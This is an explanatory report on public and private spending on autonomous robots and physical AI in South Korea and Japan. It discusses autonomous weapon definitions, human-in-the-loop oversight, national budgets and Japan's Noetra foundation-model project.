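# Public and Private Investment in Autonomous Robots in South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States, and Its Effect on Oversight

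## What are autonomous robots, and what does overseeing them involve?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses among actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, some warehouse arms and some armed drones are autonomous robots. So are many humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places and use tools designed for people. Governments and manufacturers call the AI inside such machines "physical AI". Governments in South Korea, Japan, the United States and Europe (the European Union, its member states and the United Kingdom) fund these robots, as do companies and private investors. The same governments write the rules for the robots and buy the armed ones. To find out whether the money has affected the rules, one must first define autonomy and supervision.

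ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines autonomy in its robotics vocabulary as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". In a draft of the same vocabulary, ISO adds that autonomy comes in degrees, which one can judge by the quality of a machine's decisions and by its independence. A machine can rate high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a cheap robot vacuum that bounces off the walls for an hour is very independent but makes almost no good decisions, while a far more capable machine may not move until a person presses a button.

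### Two robots at work

Engineers often describe a robot's work as a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that Amazon built to put goods onto warehouse shelves, a job that people do by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The shelves are fabric bookcases with elastic bands across the front of each bin. Stereo cameras photograph the bookcase, and neural networks trained to identify what is behind the bands use the pictures to map each bin. Other software estimates how much room the robot could make by pushing the contents aside.

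The decision is a matching problem. Up to 32 items wait in a rack, the bookcase has up to 52 bins, and the robot has several moves, from simply inserting an item to sweeping a bin's contents sideways with a thin metal plank. The basic planner prefers whichever move has succeeded most often in the past and then looks for the largest item that will go into the smallest sufficient space. A newer planner estimates the probability *p* that a particular match will succeed and compares matches by the stowing rate it expects from each:

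expected rate = *p* × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − *p*) × N / (T + t₀)

N is the number of items stowed and T the time spent so far; t₁ and t₀ are the extra time that a success and a failure would take, respectively. The robot decides by picking the option with the best number. In a trial, the newer planner raised the rate by about 7%.

One of the robot's manipulators then pulls the bands open while another slides the plank in, makes space and feeds the item into the bin from small conveyor belts on its gripper. Force sensors check whether the space is there, and if it is not, the item goes back to the rack.

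Nobody approves these placements. One worker checks items for damage and suitability and feeds three robots at once, and others clear up afterwards. Over 100,000 attempts, the robot placed 85.86% of items correctly, and in another 9.31% it failed but kept hold of the item and could try again. The remaining 4.83% were defects that a person has to put right, mostly items on the floor. Human observers supervised the robot by checking every outcome afterwards.

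The Hornet goes through the same cycle while carrying an explosive. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and destroys itself by flying into a target. The US company Perennial Autonomy makes it, and Ukraine uses it against Russian supply lines. According to an unnamed defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets within three months, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The maker publishes no specifications, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, which relies on Russian examinations of wreckage and on open reports.

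In an interview for The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov describes using these drones. Intelligence staff set priorities, such as a type of vehicle carrying a type of cargo. Units divide up a road, and each sends drones to its own stretch in what the officer calls "hunting mode". Jamming often knocks out satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that Ukraine's AI-equipped long-range drones cope by scanning roads, rivers and the shape of the land with an onboard camera and using software to compare them with satellite images loaded in advance. Near the target, the Hornet drone's software can recognise the type of vehicle and steer the drone into it. The officer said all of this can happen without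 an operator.

His unit's policy is that an operator decides anyway. He was slightly inconsistent about this, saying in the same answer that a person "usually" takes the final decision and that it should be "exclusively" the operator's.

### In, on or out of the loop

People who write about autonomy sort these arrangements by where a person stands in relation to the cycle, or loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each action. A person *on* the loop can watch the machine and stop it, but it otherwise carries on without approval. When people are *out* of the loop, nobody approves the machine's actions or watches to stop it.

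Azov's stated policy puts a person in the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, describes on-the-loop weapons, which it calls "operator-supervised", such as a system that defends a base against many incoming missiles while an operator keeps the power to stop it. People are out of the loop for each placement Amazon's robot makes, which matters little when the worst likely result is a broken toy. Their absence matters more with weapons, where the best-known example is an unconfirmed claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human input into the decision to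 attack. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and its official position is that it fields no such systems.

A machine's place in this scheme can differ between steps of the cycle. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers of the Tyuvik drone as saying that its Russian operators choose the target and the drone then strikes by itself. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that AI systems in Ukraine typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. The Hornet, however, appears able to select its target independently, according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. So the user of this weapon can choose the person's place in the scheme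 and change it without buying new hardware.

Autonomy recoups its cost partly by reducing the number of people needed per machine, and those people are often the ones supervising it. The Azov officer said that automatic engagement lets his unit launch several drones at the same time. Similarly, one Amazon worker feeds three robots.

### Robot foundation models

Engineers used to train a separate control program for each robot, task and setting (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on images, language and movement data that developers can adapt for many robots and tasks. They usually take a network already trained on pictures and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it produces motor commands. This gives the robot some general knowledge. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues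 (2026) asked their model to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup", and it did far better on such requests than earlier models. It also folded shirts on a type of robot for which they had collected no laundry data, succeeding 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for expert human operators controlling that robot on the task for the first time. Success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and 60–80% on unfamiliar ones.

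As a result, the range of jobs a robot can attempt has grown faster than the range it can do reliably. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. General-purpose AI is filling some of the gaps, at least in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) assigned 14 of its chores to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some that the trained robot model could not. The new models are hard for safety inspectors to test. An inspector can test a welding arm on the weld it will make, but there is no complete list of tasks for a robot that takes open-ended instructions, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data they cannot always tell which tasks are new to their model.

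### Four layers of oversight

The operator is the nearest layer of oversight and can act within seconds. The Azov soldier who has to approve a strike is an example, as long as the video link holds and there is time to look.

Product and safety rules apply earlier, at the design stage. The U.S. Department of Defense requires designers to build weapons that finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If a weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator. Machinery law covers factory robots, and vehicle law covers driverless cars. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, for instance, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before they sell it.

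Legislatures and auditors usually oversee robots indirectly. Legislatures approve funding and can attach conditions or demand reports, and auditors check what the money bought. To do this, they need to know what kinds of systems are being funded, which is why the Congressional Research Service explains the Pentagon's weapon categories to members of the US Congress. It notes that the categories are based mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

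International agreements are the slowest form of oversight. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its members decide by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that US and Russian opposition kept a conference in November 2026 from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty.

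### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The definition determines which weapons need special review, which ones a treaty would cover and whose budgets count toward total investment.

US Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 text said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision dropped "human". The directive defines an operator as a person, so the judgement it reserves to the operator is human even without that word, as the legal scholar Sari (2026) observes. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

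The main competing definition comes from the CCW talks. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Delegations disputed the word "identify". An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists "identify" among the most debated issues of the session it covers. When the chair restored the word, he added a subparagraph to address concern that it would narrow the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In a working paper, the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to keep the resulting wording and not reduce its scope.

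Suppose a soldier launches a loitering munition into an area with the instruction to hit fuel trucks. The munition counts as autonomous under the US definition because she has chosen only a kind of target. The US directive expressly states that a general class or a specific type, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group". The munition also counts as autonomous under the UN draft. A United Nations transcript of the expert talks records the understanding that the definition covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a class, but that a particular formation the attackers identified themselves is a different case.

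Now suppose she knows that a particular convoy is on the road but cannot see it. She times the launch so that its trucks will probably be the only ones in view when the sensor switches on. The directive treats homing munitions used in this way as semi-autonomous, so the launch plan has changed the munition's category even though the munition and its software are the same. Its category is less clear under the UN wording, because she determined the group but the munition still finds the trucks without her.

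The word "identify" could create another difference between the two definitions. The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, so for the Pentagon, selecting a target already means identifying it. If a treaty made identification a separate requirement, a government could argue that the treaty doesn't cover a crude weapon that homes in on any strong heat source, because such a weapon never identifies anything.

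Both definitions depend on what a weapon can do. A Hornet whose operator approves every strike therefore still seems to count as an autonomous weapon with a person in the loop. Spending on autonomous weapons will also include spending on many that people currently control.

### Three tests for the influence of money

Rules on robots change for many reasons, including accidents, wars, elections and better technology. Investment may be another reason, and it could either weaken oversight or strengthen it by paying for test tracks and inspectors.

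To judge whether investment changed an oversight rule, we need to know whether the rule changed after the money was committed. This requires exact dates, and funds should be dated from when a legislature or company committed them, not from when a minister announced a target. A rule that changed before then cannot be a result of the spending, though it may have been changed in the hope of attracting it. Order alone proves little, because a third factor can cause both changes. A war, for example, could lead a government to raise its budget in spring and loosen its rules in autumn.

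Laws, impact assessments and ministers' statements often give the reason for a change in oversight. A stated reason such as "to attract investment" or "to protect our industry" is fairly direct evidence that investment influenced the change. But officials choose which reasons to publish, so investment may have been a factor even when the documents don't mention it.

*Did places with less money change less?* If a country with little robot investment loosened the same rule in the same year, something other than investment probably explains the change. Four regions make a small sample, and they copy one another's rules, so this comparison will seldom settle a case without the other two.

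All three look for a change in a rule. Supervision can also decline while the rule stays the same, for instance when an inspector who used to cover ten robots has to cover a hundred. That kind of decline can show up in staffing figures.

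## What are South Korea's government and companies paying for?

South Korea's government proposed to spend 3.1 trillion won on physical AI in 2027, more than three times the 0.9 trillion won of 2026. (At 1,400 won to the dollar, a trillion won is about $714 million.) The money is for research, buying robots, and testing them in factories, farms and ports. Korean companies are also investing. The armed forces are looking for machines to do the work of soldiers they can no longer recruit.

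### From an alliance to a national plan

The industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance on 10 April 2025 with about 40 robot makers, parts suppliers, universities and prospective customers. According to Asia Economy's *Official Launch of K-Humanoid Alliance*, the government planned to invest more than 1 trillion won of public and private money by 2030 in research, a fund and company takeovers. The government's own robot-related budget for 2025 was 200 billion won. A few months later, Asia Economy's *1 Trillion Won Investment" Companies Unite* described the whole trillion as the ministry's pledge, although it included private money that the ministry did not control.

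The alliance wanted a shared robot foundation model by 2028 and a humanoid that weighs less than 60 kg, carries more than 20 kg and moves at 2.5 metres a second.

The science ministry funds two research groups, each with its own humanoid. The Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials (KIMM), a state laboratory, leads the group that built Kairos, a 170 cm tall robot that walked and shook hands at its unveiling in April 2026. KIMM wants to supply an improved version to more than 20 research institutions by mid-2027 and to run over 100 robots in a "data factory" that records their movements for training. Its budget is unclear. In 2025, Asia Economy put it at 219.4 billion won over three years, but Asia Economy's *The "K-Moonshot" Project* later gave a government budget of 100 billion won. Contributions from partners might explain the difference.

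The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) leads the other group, with several LG companies. Their 50.4 billion won project runs from 2026 to 2030. LG Electronics is designing a humanoid for mass production, and LG Energy Solution is supplying a solid-state battery that should be less likely to catch fire. Asia Economy's *South Korea Joins the Humanoid Race* (2026) reports that the team will send more than 20 robots to hospitals and care sites to help with daily tasks. That article describes the full 50.4 billion won as government investment, but the K-Moonshot article says the sum includes private money and puts state funding for both groups at about 135 billion won. If KIMM gets 100 billion of that, the state is paying KIST's group about 35 billion.

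In June 2026 the science ministry added 34 billion won over two years for Korean-made physical AI infrastructure (연, 2026, *정부, 피지컬 AI 국산화에 2년간 340억원 투입한다*). The money covers software that simulates the physical world so that robots can practise cheaply.

These sums are modest compared with the ambitions that followed. Later that month the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, set a target of 20% of the world humanoid robot market, up from about 1% (손, 2026, *김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표*). On 1 July the science ministry announced a strategy for physical AI in safety, defence, care and industry. The 1.4131 trillion won attached to the strategy is for spreading AI in the regions over five years (박, 2026, *지역 AX 1조4131억원 투자…정부, 피지컬 AI '세계 1위 도약' 시동*), so it is not a robot budget.

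### Is the August plan worth 5 trillion won or 510 billion?

On 27 August 2026 the planning and budget ministry settled on a plan for humanoids and physical AI up to 2030. Financial News' *The government will invest 5 trillion won in humanoids and Physical AI* (2026) listed 230 billion won for humanoids and 280 billion won for trials. Together these come to 510 billion won, about a tenth of the 5 trillion won in the headline.

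The headline is right. *휴머노이드·피지컬AI에 4.3조 투입…혁신기업엔 최대 100억 지원* (곽, 2026), a report on the ministry's meeting from the Korean business daily Etoday, gives 2.3 trillion won for humanoids and 2.8 trillion for trials. *정부, 4년간 휴머노이드에 2.3조·피지컬AI에 2.8조 투자* (이, 2026) gives the same figures. The English report's figure of 280 billion for trials seems to be a translation error that made it ten times too small. The error is also visible within the report, which puts the trials at 4 trillion won including private and local money. At 280 billion, the central government would be paying just 7% of its own programme.

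The state intends to spend 5.1 trillion won on the plan. 이데일리's *박홍근 “피지컬 AI·휴머노이드 생태계에 6.7조 투입…골든타임 잡겠다* (2026) gives 6.7 trillion (2.7 trillion for humanoids and 4 trillion for trials), which is the total when private and local contributions are included. Etoday's headline gives 4.3 trillion, which matches no combination of these parts.

Funding for humanoids starts at 600 billion won in 2027. It should let Korean companies mass-produce humanoids for ten industries, including shipbuilding, logistics, hospitals and hotels, and raise the Korean-made share of key components from 45% to 80%. Funding for the trials starts at 700 billion won in 2027, with more than 500 sites across large- and small-scale manufacturing, farming, construction, logistics, ports, care and defence. Park Hong-keun, the budget minister, argued that the next three years will determine who owns the technology and its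 standards, and that South Korea could otherwise come to depend on foreign companies for physical AI, as it does for graphics processors.

The cabinet approved its 2027 budget bill five days later, and Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) gives the 3.1 trillion won for physical AI in it. The August plan's 1.3 trillion for 2027 is presumably part of this, so the two should not be added together. In October the ministries told companies how to apply for some of the money. 김 (2026), in *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억*, reported these sums for 2027:

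| What the money is for | Ministry | Proposed for 2027 (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in small and medium-sized factories | SMEs and start-ups | 172.8 |
| A general-purpose model that lets robots adapt to unfamiliar tasks | Science | about 55 |
| A training centre that records robot movements | Science | 40 |
| Robots that sort irregularly shaped post | Science | 26 |
| Field trials of autonomous port machinery | Oceans | 7.35 |
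| AI that coordinates a whole port | Oceans | 4.9 |
| Cranes and carriers that move containers without a worker | Oceans | 2.92 |

The farm programme is longer and vaguer, with about 78 billion won over five years for machines that plough, tend crops and harvest. Financial News' *Budget for Key Future-Industry Components to Rise* (2026) reports a separate proposal to spend 62 billion won on sensors, actuators (the motors that move the joints) and batteries for humanoid robots, up from 11.6 billion in 2026.

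All of these were requests until the National Assembly voted on 2 December 2026. It passed a total budget of 825 trillion won by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) reports that members cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's bill and added 10.3 trillion elsewhere. A small opposition party complained that negotiators had settled disputed items in a subcommittee that keeps no minutes. This matters for oversight because there would be no record of why a robot programme grew or shrank at that stage.

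### The state as first customer

New robot makers struggle to make their first sales. Factory owners want to see a robot working somewhere else before they buy one, and makers need robots at work to collect the data that would improve them. Small production runs also keep prices high. Asia Economy found that a Korean humanoid cost between 100 and 300 million won in 2025, and that these robots were still mainly for research and teaching. The government wants to solve this problem by being the first customer.

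Under its August plan, the government would buy 250 Korean humanoids in 2027 and 1,080 by 2030 for universities and state research institutes. With four-legged robots and other types, the total would be about 1,700 in 2027 and 5,000 by 2030. According to 권 (2026), in *경제8단체 "AI로봇 공공보급 환영…피지컬 AI 강국 첫걸음*, the final budget contains 310 billion won for about 1,400 robots in 2027, and the government and parliament now aim for 15,000 by 2030. That is fewer robots in 2027 than in the August plan, but three times as many by 2030. Only the 2027 money is committed, and the rest depends on three more budgets.

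The 310 billion won is about 220 million per robot, though some of it may pay for upkeep and training. According to a brokerage cited in Financial News's *The government will directly buy 200 units* (2026), an earlier budget line had 30 billion won for 200 research humanoids, or 150 million each. The Korean start-up Robros charged about the same for its Egris-C humanoid in 2025. The government therefore doesn't seem to expect a bulk discount, which makes sense if it wants to keep the makers in business.

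Trials are a second way of creating demand. Small manufacturers can apply for up to 1 billion won over two years for a job that ordinary automation can't handle, such as gripping parts that vary in shape, and the state covers at most 70% of the cost. The limit is 2.5 billion won for dangerous jobs. The largest grants go to factories that combine several kinds of physical AI. The ministry first pays for a feasibility check and a design, then gives the best projects up to 4.5 billion won each over three years to build what they designed. Robot companies can get 200–400 million won for a one-year test of their technology.

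To help with mass production, the state pays about 4 billion won per project for robot makers to develop machines jointly with companies that would use them, such as CJ Logistics, Samsung Heavy Industries and Hotel Lotte. The industry ministry also proposed 45 billion won for a "Robot Data Factory" that would build 50 sets of training data across ten sectors. Companies can propose larger investments to the state-backed National Growth Fund.

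Yang Seung-yoon, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, points out that this gives robot makers sales, references and training data all at once. Robot makers had lobbied for it. At a forum in the National Assembly in October, Hyundai and the robot maker Rainbow Robotics warned that Chinese companies could take over the Korean market, and called for public demand and government leadership (김, 2026, *현대차·레인보우 “AI로봇 산업화, 공공수요·정부 리더십 중요*).

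The final programme sends robots to the police, the fire service and the armed forces as well as to laboratories. When eight business associations welcomed the money on 3 December, they promised to put safety first, but also asked the public to be understanding about malfunctions, communication errors and short working times in the early stages. A breakdown that would be a nuisance in a university lab could kill someone at a fire. The government could reduce this risk by demanding test results and incident reports before each new order, and buying 15,000 robots would give it a lot of bargaining power. But it also wants these companies to succeed, and 이 (2026), in *규제 문턱 낮추고 예산 늘리고"…로봇 中企, 제도 수혜 본격화*, reported in October that the industry ministry had already eased the rules on four-legged and mobile humanoid robots in workplaces.

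### What the companies have bought and promised

Company spending on robots is harder to count because it is usually part of a much larger budget. In November 2025, for example, Hyundai Motor Group said it would invest 125.2 trillion won in South Korea over five years, but that total includes cars, factories, AI and hydrogen as well as robots.

South Korea's clearest robot investment is Boston Dynamics, the US company behind the humanoid Atlas. Hyundai Motor Group and its chairman, Chung Euisun, bought 80% of it in 2021 in a deal that valued the whole company at $1.1 billion. In January 2026 the group presented a production version of Atlas and said it would have the capacity to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. It plans to have Atlas start sorting car parts at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028 and move to assembly work by 2030. The largest Korean investment in humanoids is therefore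 partly an investment in US engineering and factories.

Samsung Electronics also announced at the end of 2024 that it would pay 267 billion won to raise its stake in Rainbow Robotics to 35% and become the largest shareholder. Engineers from KAIST founded the company. KAIST is the science and technology university behind Hubo, one of South Korea's first humanoids. Samsung is also expected to show its own humanoid at the CES trade fair in January 2027, and it wants to use robots in its factories.

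LG Electronics took control of Bear Robotics, a US maker of serving robots, in 2025. LG will also show a two-legged version of its robot CLOiD at the same fair. Both companies are developing these humanoids separately from the public purchasing programme. Doosan Robotics, which makes robot arms that work alongside people, raised about 421 billion won when it listed on the stock exchange in 2023.

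Deliveries have been much smaller than the targets. In September 2025 the robot maker Robotis planned to supply 100 of its AI Worker robots to Korean industrial sites by the end of the year and to make more than 200 in 2026. Robros was about to deliver its first Egris-C robots, and its technology chief predicted that humanoids would start appearing all over South Korea within a year. In November 2025 KIST's robot could not start a handshake by itself. Even if all these plans succeeded, Korean start-ups would deliver only hundreds of robots a year. The state would buy thousands of robots like these, so the public programme could easily become the main source of income for some of their makers.

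### Fewer conscripts and more machines

South Korea relies on conscription, and its pool of young men is shrinking. The armed forces shrank by a fifth in six years, to about 450,000 troops, according to defence ministry figures released by the lawmaker Choo Mi-ae in 2025. The number of 20-year-old men fell by about 30% over the same period.

The military gets robots from both civil and defence budgets. Defence is one of the eight fields in the 2.8 trillion won trial programme, and the armed forces will receive some of the robots that the state buys as first customer, so the defence budget covers only part of military robot spending. In 2024 the defence procurement agency opened a competition, worth just under 50 billion won, for an uncrewed ground vehicle that can carry supplies, scout and fire a remotely controlled gun. Hanwha Aerospace and Hyundai Rotem, a sister company of the carmaker,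 competed for it. In 2025 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, set out to train 500,000 "drone warriors", roughly everyone in the armed forces. The plan requires many cheap drones, but a person flies each one, so most of the spending is not on autonomy.

In 2018 more than 50 researchers from around the world announced a boycott of KAIST because it had opened a laboratory for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They called it off within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST now belongs to both of the science ministry's humanoid groups.

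South Korea also built one of the first robots suspected of being able to kill on their own. Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, presented the SGR-A1 in 2006. It was a stationary sentry for the border with North Korea. It had day and night cameras, software that detected and tracked people, a loudspeaker and microphone for challenging them, and a machine gun. The army tested it in the demilitarised zone in 2010.

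Accounts differ on whether the robot could fire by itself. In 2007 Jean Kumagai wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it had an automatic mode in which it could decide to shoot, although a Samsung engineer told her that a human should make that decision. She explained that the robot did not have to tell friend from foe, because anyone who crossed the line counted as an enemy. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman told the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically at what they detected.

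Both accounts could be true if Samsung or the army removed or disabled the automatic mode before the trial. Without that mode, the SGR-A1 was a remotely operated gun with cameras. If the mode was available and soldiers left it off, the SGR-A1 was still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definition, and the only safeguard was an order not to use the mode.

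## What are Japan's government and companies paying for?

The Japanese government's largest payment in 2026, 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion at 163 yen to the dollar), is for an AI model that other companies can use to build robot software. South Korea's government, by contrast, mostly pays to test and buy robots. Japan's government also expects 10.5 trillion yen (about $64 billion) of public and private investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040, but nearly all of that is a forecast. SoftBank has agreed to buy one of the world's largest robot makers, and Japan's armed forces are buying drones to defend the coast.

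### How firm is the 10.5 trillion yen?

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government presented a growth strategy covering 17 fields in June 2026 and finalised it in July. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040* puts the total investment at more than 370 trillion yen. Physical AI accounts for 10.5 trillion, or 78.5 trillion with the semiconductors it needs, according to JST's *Toward a "Strong and Prosperous Japan"* (2026). About 87% of the larger amount is for chips. Takaichi prefers the larger figure, and GENIAC's *Event Report* (2026), from the industry ministry's AI support programme, quotes her as expecting 80 trillion yen for "Physical AI, including semiconductors".

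The Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額* says officials reached these totals by drafting a package of support for each technology, asking the main companies what they planned or expected to invest with that support, and adding up the answers. Where companies had no clear plans, officials extrapolated from market growth. A later Cabinet Office paper adds that the state's share is based on "mechanical" assumptions about how much support a technology needs at each stage of development, and that the government will revise them as it draws up its budgets. The 10.5 trillion yen is therefore an estimate of what the government and companies might spend over 15 years if the subsidies are paid and have the intended effect.

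The only large sum of state money behind it so far is 387.3 billion yen from the budget for fiscal 2026, which began in April. That is less than 4% of the total. Press reports have sometimes made the commitment sound larger. In April 2026 Hong, retelling a TechCrunch article for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote that Japan had decided to invest about $6.3 billion. That is roughly equal to the trillion yen that the government "intends to invest" in AI, according to the minister for AI strategy, whom JST quotes in *Two working groups hold inaugural meetings* (2026).

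The government may soon spend more. For fiscal 2027 it is creating a budget category for its strategic fields that lets ministries request as much as they think necessary and plan over several years. JST reports that officials will review progress and can change budgets that attract little private investment. The cabinet usually settles its draft budget in late December, and parliament votes on it in the following months.

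### Ten million robots

The government's growth strategy, *日本成長戦略* (2026), aims for more than 30% of the world market for AI robots in 2040, worth 20 trillion yen. This is based on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that the world market will be 60 trillion yen. A 30% share may be hard to reach, even though Japanese manufacturers had about 70% of the market for industrial robots in 2022. Investors quoted by Hong see Japan's strength in components such as motors and sensors, while US and Chinese companies are moving faster on complete systems.

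The government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040. Japanese factories had about 450,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If the entire 10.5 trillion yen were spent on buying the 10 million, each robot could cost only about 1 million yen ($6,400). Either the robots will have to be very cheap, or buyers will have to spend a lot more than the estimate.

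The government's AI robotics strategy, *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026), lists 18 fields for these robots, including care, farming, shipbuilding, policing and defence. It starts with eight kinds of task that recur across these fields, such as inspection, carrying things, cleaning and loading pallets. It leaves work that needs dexterous fingers until about 2030 or later because the technology is too difficult and expensive. This order is sensible because AI robots still do little in real settings, according to The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

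Companies want the robots mainly because they cannot find workers. Hogil Doh of the venture capital firm Global Brain told TechCrunch that Japan's working-age population will fall by about 15 million over the next 20 years. He would judge progress by whether customers pay for robots after a trial, how often the machines break down and how often a person has to step in. The government's target is the number of robots installed, which measures none of these.

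Like South Korea, Japan plans for the state to be a dependable buyer of robots for disaster response, construction, research and defence. The government's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, a summary of its robot policies, does not give a number of robots or a budget for these purchases. It promises a certification system for safety, security and privacy, and says support for robots will be linked to it, but both are still plans. If a company had to pass certification to get a subsidy, the investment would strengthen oversight.

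### What Noetra has to build

On 30 June 2026 the industry ministry (METI) chose the company Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, to develop a Japanese multimodal foundation model, which handles images, sound and sensor readings as well as text. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda founded Noetra earlier in the year, and each took a stake of more than 10%, according to *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*, a Jiji Press news report.

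Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* lists 44 investors in Noetra and names 42 of them. Those named include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, three of the largest banks and several steelmakers, but not Toyota. The announcement doesn't give the amount each invested. Many of the project's engineers are on loan from these companies, and Daisuke Okanohara, chief executive of the AI company Preferred Networks, leads the model's development, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026).

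The first step for Noetra's model is to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use, according to METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), the ministry's plan for evaluating the project. The model will not control robots by itself at first. Companies could then adapt it to a factory or a vehicle, or use it to generate artificial training data. The AI Robot Association, a separate group, is developing a robot foundation model with state support and plans to publish a trial version around June 2027.

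| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| By March 2027 | Noetra releases a first model, for language and reasoning |
| April 2027 | Construction starts on a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia processors |
| March 2028 | The first contract ends |
| June 2028 | The computing centre opens |
| March 2029 | A model that also handles images, video and audio is ready |
| March 2031 | A model that also reasons about space and physical properties is ready |

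The ministry is paying partly for security reasons. NEDO, the state agency that manages the project, argues in its basic plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, that physical AI will absorb Japanese factory data that companies will want to protect. It adds that foreign export rules could affect the market for such models, and that the necessary processors cost more than a private Japanese company could afford alone.

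Developers and companies in Japan will get the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), some may also use the model in business abroad. AIST will do the more exploratory research with institutions in the United States, Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

NEDO will own the intellectual property in the model Noetra develops, which is unusual for publicly funded research in Japan. The agency's call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), sets this rule so that no single company can monopolise the model. This lets the state influence the terms of the licence. But a company that has the weights can run the model on its own computers, and unless the licence requires reports, the state may never find out which robots use it.

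### From 387 billion yen to a trillion

Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026) gives the award as 387.3 billion yen, the project's whole budget for fiscal 2026. But NEDO capped proposals at 383.4 billion yen, and the difference may pay for management and the separate studies that NEDO commissions. One table in METI's plan lists 378.299 billion yen, which is probably a typo for 387.299 billion, since that rounds to the official figure.

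State support could reportedly reach a trillion yen over five years if the project goes well (Ticong, 2026, *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*), but no one has promised this. NEDO let applicants propose their own five-year total and treats it as provisional. To get the remaining 600 billion yen or so, Noetra has to pass reviews that METI calls stage gates, where outside experts judge its results and whether the investment still makes sense. One review each year determines whether the ministry may request the next year's money, and another determines whether that money is paid out. Noetra also has quarterly check-ins. The government has to put the money in each budget, parliament has to approve it, and NEDO has to agree on a new contract after March 2028. NEDO can change the project, cut its funding or stop it.

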